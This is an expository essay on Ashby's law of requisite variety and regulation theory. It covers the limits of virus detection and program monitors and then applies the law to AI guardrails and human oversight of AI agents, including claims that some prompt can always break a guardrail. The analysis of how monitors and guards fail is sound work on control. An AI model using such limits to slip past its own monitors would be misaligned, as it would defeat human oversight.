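A designer can take this shortcut only if they can test whole groups of possibilities at once. A machine with fifty dials, each with 25 positions, has about $10^{70}$ settings. If each dial controls a separate part and the designer can test the parts one by one, 1,250 tests are enough. If every dial affects every part, the designer may have to search through combinations of all fifty dials. Ashby calls machines with separable parts *reducible*. He thinks a designer's chance of building a large regulator in a reasonable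 time depends largely on whether it can be made reducible.

### Amplifying a regulator

If a water bath needs a hundred corrections a day, each up or down, its owner has to make 36,500 one-bit choices a year. Ashby supposes that the owner could instead build a thermostat by making choices worth 1,000 bits. Over a year, this would amplify the owner's choices about 36 times.

The law rules out direct magnification of this kind, just as the conservation of energy prevents a crane driver from lifting a locomotive with his arm alone. The driver can lift it because an engine supplies the power. Ashby says the owner's choices need a similar supplement. Some of it comes from whoever manufactured the parts, and much of it comes from the water, whose temperature the thermostat senses continuously without the owner's involvement. Similarly, twenty men could not adjust the temperature and humidity of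 two thousand rooms by hand, but they might be able to keep two thousand air conditioners in repair.

The gain depends on repetition. The thermostat needs only 1,000 bits because the same rule is right on all 36,500 occasions. If each occasion needed a new rule, the owner would have to keep designing all year.

The British management consultant Stafford Beer applied these ideas to running organisations in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). A manager has far less variety than the company he manages, and the company has far less than its market. Beer proposed reducing the variety that reaches the manager, which he called *attenuation*, and amplifying the variety of the manager's own actions. He called the whole method *variety engineering*. Summaries and reports that list only exceptions are attenuators. Delegation is an amplifier, and so is a standing policy,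 since one rule about refunds can settle thousands of cases.

Beer tried this on a national scale in Chile, where he worked from 1971 for Salvador Allende's government on Project Cybersyn, a system for managing nationalised industry. Factories sent a small number of figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer program checked them for unusual changes. The factory got the first warning, and higher levels became involved only if it did not solve the problem in time. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before it was fully operational.

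Attenuation reduces the variety the manager sees, but the disturbances are as varied as before. A manager who receives only the average temperature of two thousand rooms cannot tell whether half are freezing and half are too hot. Attenuation can still work if the discarded differences do not matter, or if someone lower down deals with them. In Beer's scheme the factories dealt with most of these differences, so the regulator was the whole organisation, which had far more variety than the people at the top.

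### The homeostat

A thermostat keeps the rule its designer gave it. In the late 1940s Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that changes its own settings when it fails.

One part of the machine has four needles that push and pull on one another electrically. Depending on the settings, they come to rest in the centre or swing out to the ends of their range. The other part has a relay and four switches that determine how the needles affect one another. Each switch has 25 positions, which gives 390,625 combinations. While the needles are not stable at the centre, the relay is on and the switches keep moving to new positions. Once the needles settle there, the relay goes off and the switches stay where they are.

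If an experimenter changes one of the inputs, the needles may swing outwards. The switches then move until they reach a combination that brings the needles back. Ashby explains this with the general principle that two coupled machines can be at rest together only if each is at rest under the conditions that the other provides. He built the switches so that they can rest only when the needles are central, and they therefore "veto" every other resting state.

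The resistors on the switches had values from a published table of random numbers. Ashby had to specify what counted as success and make sure the search stopped there, but he did not need to know which combination would solve which problem. To an observer who cannot see the table, the machine seems to try combinations at random and keep whatever works.

The law still applies to the homeostat. A regulator that adjusts itself can have much more variety than one with a single setting, but that variety is limited. The homeostat's behaviour is fully determined for an observer who knows the resistors, and Ashby counts 781,250 states in the part that contains the relay and the switches (390,625 combinations, with the relay on or off). If none of the combinations can steady the needles under some new condition, the switches will keep moving for ever.

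The homeostat's search is also slow. Each trial shows only whether the needles are stable, which is at most one bit, and singling out one of 390,625 combinations takes 18.6 bits. Even a perfect series of yes-or-no questions would need 19 steps. The homeostat tries one combination at a time, so if only one worked, a random search would take 390,625 trials on average. The machine is practical only if a fair share of the combinations work.

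Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, point out that a regulator which responds to errors cannot remove them completely, because it needs an error to respond to. They give the example of a cow, whose brain contains a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. This centre acts only as a reserve, though. When ice-cold air blows over the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body reacts before the blood has cooled, so the cow's temperature rises without falling first.

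Finally, conditions must stay the same long enough for a successful setting to be useful. Ashby says an animal can learn a maze only if the maze keeps its pattern from day to day. Learning from failure helps little against an opponent who changes the maze each time.

### What a bit of feedback is worth

In the previous section, Touchette and Lloyd put a limit on how much a controller gains by observing the system it controls. Let $X$ be the system's state before the controller acts, $X'$ its state afterwards and $C$ the action that the controller selects. A controller that acts without observing $X$ is *open-loop*, like a hand brake, and one that observes first is *closed-loop*. The reduction in entropy is $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$, and the bound is

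$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C),$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the state and the action. In their longer paper of 2004, Touchette and Lloyd prove it as follows.

1. After the observation, an average uncertainty of $H(X|C)$ about the state remains.
2. The controller is now in the position of an open-loop controller that faces a narrower range of states. Its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, so $H(X'|C) \geq H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
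3. Someone who does not know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the result, so $H(X') \geq H(X'|C)$.
4. Therefore $H(X) - H(X') \leq H(X) - H(X|C) + \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, and $H(X) - H(X|C)$ is $I(X;C)$.

The open-loop term is the most entropy that any action could remove from any distribution of starting states. This can be more than any action could remove from the actual distribution.

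Suppose a system is equally likely to be in state 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. Action A sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 unchanged. Action B sends states 3 and 4 to state 1, but moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Without an observation, either action removes only half a bit. A controller that learns whether the state is in the lower or upper pair can use A for the lower pair and B for the upper. The system then always ends in state 1, which removes all 2 bits.

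One bit of information has improved the result by one and a half bits. The bound still holds, because action A removes one bit from a system that is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, which makes the limit 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The common summary, that a bit of observation is worth at most one bit of control, is therefore true only if one compares the controller with the best its actions could do from any starting point.

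A controller can also fail to use all the information its sensor provides. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures how far a quantity is from its target and subtracts the measurement. If the sensor's errors vary as much as the quantity does, and both have a bell-shaped distribution, the measurement provides half a bit of information. Subtracting the whole measurement gains nothing, because it replaces the original error with an equally large one from the sensor. Subtracting half the measurement instead reduces uncertainty about the quantity by the full half bit.

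Some systems create new uncertainty by themselves. In a chaotic system, for example, small differences between states grow with time. If uncertainty grows by at least one bit per step whatever the controller does without observing the system, Touchette and Lloyd's result implies that the controller must gather at least one bit of information about the system per step to stop that growth.

Like Ashby's law, the bound concerns uncertainty, not whether the final state is good. It also covers only a single step of control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions, which can weight large errors more heavily than small ones.

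### Must a good regulator be a model?

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper has become a slogan. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong forum post, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

In the theorem, the system produces an event $s$ with a fixed probability, the regulator responds with $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. A regulator is *optimal* if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. Its behavior is therefore a function $h$ from the system's events to the regulator's responses, which is what they mean by a model.

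For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to $s$ with $r_1$ and sometimes with $r_2$, and that these lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome slightly more often would make the outcomes more unequal and so lower their entropy. A change from 70:30 to 80:20, for example, lowers it from 0.88 to 0.72 bits. The regulator was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So all the responses an optimal regulator uses for $s$ must lead to the same outcome, and one can keep any one of them and drop the others.

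This is a weaker claim than the paper's title. In the second table game in the previous section, three of the four columns give an a in row 3. A player who rolls a die to choose among those three still gets an a every time, but the player's move is no longer a function of the row. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators can be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex.

The function can also be trivial. Even a response that never changes, such as always playing column γ when D avoids row 5, counts as a model under the definition. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a definition covers systems that do not use an internal model, so the theorem gives no evidence that models are necessary. Any constant outcome, right or wrong, also meets the definition of success.

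A regulator can be much simpler than the system if many different events call for the same response. The theorem allows this because $h$ may give the same response to all of them, as Ashby's butler does when he serves sherry to both men. People who use the theorem often take it to require more than this. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, take it to mean that a regulator must contain a good approximation of the system, and they describe one-to-one mappings between the two.

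There have been several attempts to repair the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth gives a condition under which the simplest optimal regulator must build an internal model. The condition is an information bottleneck between what the regulator observes and the point where it acts. Because little information can get through, the regulator has to pass on the information that matters.

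*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition, in which a regulator is good if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. The paper proves that an observer can interpret each internal state of any good regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and that these beliefs change consistently as new observations arrive. However, the observer supplies this interpretation, and it may not be very useful.

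Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Their opposite extreme is a detective, whose state of mind changes with every clue as the list of suspects shrinks. Ashby's three-rule machine is much closer to the doorstop, because its state depends only on the latest disturbance.

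## Fixed rules against malicious programs, 1984 to 2006

Computer security researchers faced the problem of using fixed rules against inventive opponents decades before anyone wrote rules for chatbots. An antivirus program inspects other programs and decides which of them may run. Its rules stay fixed between updates, but attackers can always write another program.

Computer scientists used logic, not Ashby's law, to work out the limits of fixed rules against malicious programs. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues later applied his law to computer security in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013), and could find no earlier academic work that brought cybernetics to the subject.

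### Viruses and signatures

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen, a doctoral student in California, thought of what he calls the first computer virus. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defines a virus as a program that can alter other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Whenever someone uses an infected program, the copy runs with all of that person's permissions. Cohen wrote his virus in eight hours. In each of five trials on a shared Unix computer, it gained complete control in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. The administrators had agreed to the trials but banned any more after seeing the results.

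Cohen's definition also covers some useful programs. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Someone with a perfect virus detector would therefore still have to decide which viruses to stop.

The simplest defence is to look for known viruses. A *signature* is a pattern, such as a short sequence of bytes, that occurs in a known malicious program and rarely in harmless ones. A scanner searches each file for every signature on its list and blocks the file if it finds one.

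Cohen's sample virus puts the line 1234567 at the start of each program it infects, so that it can recognise programs it has already infected. A user can stop this virus with a "run" command that refuses any program starting with that line. If the attacker knows about the check and changes the line to 123456, the check stops working.

Such changes are easy to make. Cohen notes that an author can add statements that do not affect what a virus does. If each of twenty places in the code may or may not contain such a statement, one virus has over a million versions.

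Signature lists grew quickly as a result. The firewall designer Marcus Ranum wrote in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that a typical antivirus package could detect more than 75,000 viruses. The antivirus company Symantec (2009) announced that it had created more than 1.6 million signatures in 2008, or about 4,400 a day. These made up over 60% of all the signatures it had ever created.

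There were still far more malicious programs than signatures. Symantec counted over 240 million distinct new malicious programs in 2009, twice as many as in 2008, according to Help Net Security's *100 potential attacks per second blocked in 2009*. The 2008 count works out to about 75 new programs for each new signature that year. Some signatures probably caught many variants each, because a signature detects any program that contains its pattern, just as the water bath's three rules work on any sequence of draughts and sunshine. But a company usually needs a sample of a malicious program before it can extract a pattern, so a list of signatures offers little protection against a really new program.

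### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A better scanner would predict an unfamiliar program's behavior from its code, without needing samples. Two theorems limit how well any scanner can do this.

The first concerns the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop a minute later. Working out the answer from the program's code may also be hard. For example, a program that searches all whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could tell whether it stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

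Work that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. The usual proof assumes that such a program, H, exists and uses it to build another program, T. Given the text of any program P, T runs H to check whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. T then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops at once if H outputs no.

When T receives its own text, T runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always be right about halting. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *decidable* if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time, and the halting problem is undecidable.

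Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's result for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program answers 7 to every input. Given any program P and an input for it, one can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on the given input, and answers 7 if P stops. Q answers 7 to every input exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could always recognise this property would solve the halting problem. The same proof works for other properties if Q does something else after P stops.

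Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines. For the properties it does cover, the theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but an algorithm can still be right about a great many.

### A program that does the opposite

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, used the same kind of argument to show that no program can identify every virus without error.

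1. Suppose a detector, D, reads any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. An attacker writes a program, C, that includes a copy of D and uses it to examine C itself.
3. If D's answer is "virus", C infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", C infects other programs.
4. In the first case C is not a virus, and in the second it is. D is wrong both times, so no such detector exists.

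The makers of D can correct this error by adding C to a list of exceptions. But that makes a new detector, and an attacker can write a new program that does the opposite of what it predicts. Cohen says that for any virus there is a detection scheme that can catch it, but that no scheme can catch all viruses.

C is a contrived example, and a cautious detector could call it a virus. C would then do no harm, and the only mistake would be a false alarm about a program nobody needs. But the limit also applies to less contrived programs. Suppose a program performs a long calculation and then infects other programs. It is a virus only if the calculation ends, so a detector that was always right about such programs would solve the halting problem. Someone could write such a program without a copy of the detector, so keeping the detector secret would not remove the limit.

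The proof does not establish how often a detector will be wrong. David Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice. Cohen had suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses. For example, a system could raise an alarm when a program performs a rare action more often than a set threshold. He also saw that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

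Cohen thought complete isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe at the time. A computer that receives nothing from other computers cannot catch a virus from them, but its users lose the benefit of other people's work. He expected less drastic restrictions to lead gradually toward isolation too. If a system cannot trace exactly where information has been, it has to block some harmless sharing to be safe, and it becomes less useful over time.

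### Why more responses would not help

Cohen's obstacle is different from Ashby's. A table like Ashby's would have a row for every possible program and two columns, for the verdicts "virus" and "not a virus", with each cell marked "right" or "wrong". Every row would contain a "right", so two responses are enough to provide a correct verdict for every program.

Ashby's law does not guarantee any errors in this table. It limits a regulator only if each outcome can occur a limited number of times in a column, and here "right" occurs infinitely often in both columns. Cohen proved that no program can work out every correct verdict, even though they all exist.

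Adding responses can help a regulator that has too few, but it would not help Cohen's detector. Even if the detector could return a hundred grades of suspicion, C could still check whether its grade would let it run, and spread only if it would. The difficulty comes from self-reference, because C contains the detector and its behaviour depends on the detector's output.

Cohen's proof also differs from Ashby's game in the order of play. In Ashby's game, R moves after D, and Ashby's minimum would hold even if D knew nothing about R's strategy. Cohen's attacker sees R's whole strategy, the detector's code, before writing C, because the proof needs a program built from the detector it defeats.

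### Watching a program run

Cohen's detector has to classify a program before it runs. A *monitor* instead watches the program's actions and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules monitors can enforce.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Each action is harmless alone, so separate rules for reading and sending would allow the forbidden combination, as the pharmacist's separate rules for warfarin and aspirin did. The monitor can enforce the policy on action sequences of any length by storing only one bit, which records whether the program has read a file yet.

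Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens. The monitor must be able to detect a violation from what the program has done so far, because it cannot observe the program's future or other ways the run might have gone.

This excludes some important policies. One is that a program must not reveal a secret number. If the program prints a 7, the monitor cannot determine from that run alone whether the 7 depends on the secret. That would also require knowing what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. Another is that every user must eventually get access to a printer. However long a user has waited, access might still come, so the program has never definitely broken the rule.

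A monitor also cannot make a program do something good. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything else until it provides the service, but the program may do nothing.

In practice, a monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property. It has to detect every relevant action, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. It also needs enough control to prevent a violation. A fixed limit on how long anyone may wait is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time continues to pass.

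### Which policies each method can enforce

In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitors with other enforcement methods in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. They proved that reading a program before it runs is enough to exactly enforce a policy if and only if the policy is decidable. They include ordinary virus scanners among the methods that work by reading. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make a corresponding distinction for guards that check the output of language models.

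The policy that a program must stop within 100 steps is decidable. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so one can test it on every possible input of that length. With a two-symbol alphabet, however, there are about $10^{30}$ such inputs, and checking them all would take far too long.

No scanner can correctly decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. A scanner could enforce a stricter policy, such as requiring programs to stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject every program that takes longer to stop.

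Hamlen and colleagues give a ban on writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, as an example of a policy that requires a monitor. No scanner can enforce this ban exactly by reading programs, because a program might write there only after a calculation that may never end. A monitor can enforce it without determining whether the calculation will end, because it can stop the program just before the program writes to the boot sector.

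The boot-sector policy does not get around Cohen's proof. It covers a specific action, whereas a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. A monitor could enforce a rule against infection only after someone had specified which changes to a program count as infection, and compilers change programs all the time.

Hamlen and colleagues also considered rewriting a program before it runs. If the original program already complied with the policy, the rewritten one must be equivalent to it. Suppose administrators want to hide the existence of a secret file, so a program must behave as if the file were not there. A monitor cannot enforce this policy, because it would have to compare the run with one in which the file did not exist. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret one. The rewriter does not need to determine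 whether the original program would have misused the information.

The following table shows which methods can enforce four policies exactly.

| Policy | Reading beforehand | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
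| The program stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

A monitor can enforce the first policy because it can run the scanner's checks when the program loads. However, monitoring usually slows programs down, and it may detect a violation halfway through a task, so that someone has to undo the work already done.

The 2006 paper also corrected earlier work that had overestimated what monitors can enforce. A monitor that can only end programs cannot enforce a policy that programs must never end. In a less artificial case, a program declares that it has finished with a resource, and the system gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor will detect the violation, but by then both programs have access.

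Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons enforcement can fail. The mechanism may lack information about the events that matter, or it may have that information but be unable to compute the right answer. Ashby's general with his ten signallers has the first problem, and Cohen's detector has the second.

### Ranum's case for allowlists

In his essay, Ranum attacks letting everything through unless it is on a list of threats. Early network managers blocked a few services they knew to be dangerous and allowed the rest. Ranum calls this "Default Permit" and says it led to an endless arms race, because each time a weakness was found in a service they had allowed, they had to decide whether to block it. Listing threats, which he calls "Enumerating Badness", made some sense when there were only about fifteen well-known ways to break into a network, but he thinks it stopped making sense around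 1992.

He compares the 75,000 viruses in a typical antivirus package with the 30 or so legitimate programs he had installed on his own computer. He argues that it would be much easier to list the 30 programs and let nothing else run. Such a list is called an *allowlist*, or a *whitelist* in older sources.

Ranum had used the idea on a bank's website. He persuaded his client to list every correctly formed web address on the site and divert all other requests, instead of diverting known attacks as the client had wanted. He reports that the site held up well. He had also used the idea to search computer logs for signs of trouble. His software discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which included problems he would never have thought to look for.

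An allowlist avoids Cohen's problem, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is harmful, by checking only whether a program matches an entry on a list. In Ashby's terms, the owner imposes a constraint on what can run. Unlike the pilot who changes his habits to escape Ashby's gunner, an attacker cannot remove this constraint just by writing a different program. In exchange, the owner gives up every harmless program that is not on the list.

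Ranum's comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets all the world's known viruses against the programs on one person's computer. In Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, Carey Nachenberg of Symantec argued that most companies could hardly keep a complete and current allowlist, because users install millions of legitimate applications every day from hundreds of thousands of vendors. Symantec sold antivirus software, so it had a reason to say this, but the difficulty is real for anyone whose list has to suit many different users. Nachenberg thought allowlists worked much better for a locked-down server.

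According to the trade magazine Dr. Dobb's, a company using an allowlist has to inventory its approved software and revise the list for upgrades and patches. An allowlist therefore needs updates too, but they follow the owner's decisions, not the attackers'. Ranum expected executives to object that their networks were too complicated for such an inventory. He replied by asking how someone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what their technology was doing.

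In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting* (2011), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that most computers run too wide a variety of software for a fixed list of permitted programs. He made an exception for machines with a narrow purpose, such as those in hotel lobbies. He also asked who would control the list. On the iPhone, Apple decided what its customers could run, partly for commercial reasons. Schneier disliked this loss of freedom but conceded that it did not seem to have hurt sales.

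An allowlist can also let in more than its owner intended. Cohen had pointed out that data and programs are not fundamentally different, since what one program reads as data may be instructions for it to carry out. If the list includes an interpreter for the Basic programming language, a user can run any Basic program in it, including a virus. The owner would also have to limit what the listed programs can do. Cohen's extreme example is a system that can only display files, not alter them. He thought this might be enough for reading mail, but certainly not for developing software.

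## The law applied to AI safety rules: what the counting argument proves

Virus researchers worked without Ashby's law, but several AI papers published in 2026 return to it to argue that people will struggle to control AI systems. Some treat the law as a helpful analogy and others as a proof.

### Ashby's law in recent papers on AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* applies the law most broadly. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and names requisite variety as one of four conditions for it. The other three are that someone can set and change the goals, that the system keeps sensing, deciding and acting, and that its parts do not work against each other.

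The paper distinguishes *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will do. If the owner of a heating system limits its power to save fuel, its effective variety is lower than its intrinsic variety. An army may have enough soldiers and guns to repel an attack but be unable to move them in time, and an enemy who knows this can attack a place they don't defend. A chatbot would have the same weakness if it could recognise a request for malware but its settings let it answer anyway.

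According to the paper, a heating system that cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard lacks variety. This stretches the word, because the heater lacks power. A more powerful heater might keep the room warm with a single switch. In Ashby's terms, the blizzard is a row of the table with no acceptable outcome, and giving the weak heater more settings only adds columns that also fail. The law fits the paper's missile defence example better. A defence may be able to shoot down any single missile but not a thousand at once, because each missile needs its own shot.

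Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, turn six laws of cybernetics into design principles for AI *agents*, systems that use a language model and tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. They state Ashby's law as a theorem that complete control of an environment requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the environment. They leave out Ashby's condition that no column of the table repeats an outcome, without which the theorem is false. They then require an agent's possible outputs and its possible internal states each to have at least as much variety as the world it works in.

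A smoke alarm is a counterexample. It has two outputs, noise and silence, and very few internal states, yet it can respond correctly to any number of different fires. The principle is reasonable if it counts only differences in the world that call for different behaviour. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) includes this restriction in its version of the law, under which a system needs at least as much complexity as any set of events that "require distinct responses".

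In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Mick Ashby combines requisite variety with the good regulator theorem and seven other requirements, and argues that a regulator that meets all nine will be both effective and ethical.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which discusses legal audits of AI agents, makes the most modest claim of these papers. It argues that an audit should not be the only form of oversight, because an audit happens once while agents keep producing new behaviour. It calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". One could reach the same conclusion without Ashby's law, since an inspector who visits once cannot respond to anything that happens afterwards.

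### Does human oversight fail mathematically?

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, make a much stronger claim. They write that human oversight of AI agents without technical help "fails mathematically, not managerially". Let $A$ be the agents' behaviour and $O$ the overseers' behaviour. Their first condition for successful oversight is

$$H(O) \geq H(A) - H(A|O).$$

Every overseer meets this condition, because the right-hand side is the mutual information between $A$ and $O$, which cannot exceed the entropy of either. Suppose agents have a million equally likely behaviours, or about 20 bits, and an overseer approves or rejects each one by tossing a coin. The toss is independent of the behaviour, so $H(A|O)$ is still 20 bits and the right-hand side is zero. The overseer's entropy is 1 bit, so it meets the condition.

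The argument therefore depends on the paper's second condition,

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \geq V_{\text{agents}},$$

where $G$ is the gain that overseers get from tools that sort, summarise and prioritise what the agents do. Telukunta and colleagues require this to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and would stop a company from deploying its agents if it did not. Without tools, they argue, oversight must fail sooner or later, because the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies as a company adds agents and tools, while the variety of a human mind stays fixed.

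Whether this condition fails depends on how one counts the agents' variety. If every behaviour needed its own response, people would soon run out of responses. But a supervisor who only has to approve or stop each action needs only two responses, however many actions there are.

Time is more likely to be the problem. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a supervisor needs ten seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 278 hours a day. The supervisor is too narrow a channel, like Ashby's general with his ten signallers. But the company could hire 35 people to work eight-hour shifts, or ask its supervisors to check only the risky actions. Telukunta and colleagues themselves recommend sending only exceptions to people. The failure therefore seems at least partly managerial.

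### The popular argument

News about AI guardrails often suggests a simpler argument, about rules instead of supervisors. In the announcement of Vassilev's proof, NIST blames the richness of human language, which makes it "infinitely ambiguous" to check prompts against a finite set of rules. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, some prompt will always make an AI system ignore its rules, however carefully its designers wrote them. The proof itself uses self-reference, as Gödel's did, but many readers will probably fill in the reasoning like this:

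1. A safeguard has a finite set of rules.
2. People can combine words into new inputs without limit.
3. Therefore some input escapes the rules.

Someone who has heard of Ashby may add that the inputs have more variety than the rules, so his law guarantees the failure.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It also requires that each rule cover only a finite number of inputs, which is usually false. The rule against messages that contain a digit covers infinitely many, and the water bath needed only three rules for $3^{400}$ possible years.

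Buono (2026), an independent researcher, presents a version of the popular argument as mathematics in the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*. Buono claims that all finite systems of symbols, including security software, AI systems and legal codes, share a limit that comes from "finite coverage". One step in the argument is the claim that any finite set of rules for rewriting expressions must leave some expressions that no rule can change.

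Buono's own example has two rules that together can add any two whole numbers. One of them replaces $0 + x$ with $x$, where $x$ can be any expression, so this rule alone covers infinitely many sums. Buono's example of an expression that the rules cannot change is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are new constants from outside the system. A safeguard could handle every such case by rejecting anything that contains an unknown symbol.

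The word "escapes" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no rule mentions an input, or that the safeguard gives the input the wrong verdict. A safeguard has to do something with every input, including those its rules do not mention. An allowlist refuses such inputs, and this may be the right decision.

### Eight prompts and two responses

A small table is enough to test whether Ashby's law supports the popular argument. The table and calculations below apply his definitions to safety rules, which he did not do himself. Suppose four of eight possible prompts are harmful, and a guard can either let the chatbot answer or make it refuse.

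| Prompt | Answer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **1** (harmless) | right | wrong |
| **2** (harmless) | right | wrong |
| **3** (harmless) | right | wrong |
| **4** (harmless) | right | wrong |
| **5** (harmful) | wrong | right |
| **6** (harmful) | wrong | right |
| **7** (harmful) | wrong | right |
| **8** (harmful) | wrong | right |

The eight prompts have a variety of 3 bits and the two responses have 1 bit. Each outcome occurs four times in each column, so $k = 4$ and $\log_2 k = 2$. Ashby's law then gives

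$$V_O \geq V_D - \log_2 k - V_R = 3 - 2 - 1 = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

Zero bits means a single outcome, so the law allows the guard to be right every time. The guard can do so by answering prompts 1 to 4 and refusing prompts 5 to 8.

The short form of the law, which Wang and colleagues use, leaves out $k$ and gives a minimum of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Two bits would require at least four different outcomes, but the table contains only two.

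With $N$ prompts and only two outcomes, one outcome must fill at least half of any column, so $k$ is at least $N/2$ and $\log_2 k$ is at least $\log_2 N - 1$. With two responses, the minimum can therefore never rise above zero, whether there are eight prompts or all $10^{143}$ texts of a hundred characters.

Outcomes can be classed as simply "right" or "wrong" even though the chatbot gives a different answer to each of the four harmless prompts. If it uses one standard refusal message for the others, there are five acceptable outcomes instead of one. This variety isn't a failure of regulation, because people want different answers to different questions. The chatbot's output should vary with the prompt, as long as it stays within the acceptable set.

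### Telling the prompts apart

The guard has enough responses, but it may not be able to identify which response each prompt needs. Suppose it can only check whether a prompt contains the word "explosive". Three of the four harmful prompts contain it, and so does a harmless one about safety in quarries. If the guard refuses these four prompts and answers the rest, it makes two errors, refusing the quarry question and answering the fourth harmful prompt. No other rule based only on this check makes fewer errors.

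The guard might improve if it could pass difficult prompts to a human reviewer, but the improvement would come from the reviewer noticing differences that the guard misses, not from the guard having a third response. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, explains more generally that the more different actions a regulator may need, the less likely a randomly chosen one is to work. A regulator with more actions therefore also has to be better at choosing among them.

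Wang and colleagues also recognise this problem. They write that an agent with many possible outputs but poor internal representations cannot select the right output. But they mistakenly measure the necessary representations against all the variety in the world. To get all eight verdicts right, a guard needs only the one bit of information about each prompt that determines the correct verdict.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) includes an experiment on what a regulator needs to see, in which language models judged other models' work. The measured effect of the judge's feedback was −0.120 when it was shown none of the constraints in the original instruction, +0.042 when it was shown 63% of them, and +0.048 when it was shown all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first 63%.

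The same paper compares ways for the judge to report its findings. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and the judge's actual scores carried 1.56. The paper also tries free text and more structured reports. The ranking of the formats followed the accuracy of the reports rather than the number of bits they carried.

Any guard that reads only the text will get some prompts wrong. A nurse and a poisoner might ask in the same words how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. They should get different responses, but the guard receives the same prompt from both, so it must be wrong in one case. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* calls ambiguity the "Achilles' heel" of modern guardrails, because they have to infer what a user intends from what the user writes. More rules or monthly updates would not help, because the guard would need information about the person asking.

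### The guard that refuses everything

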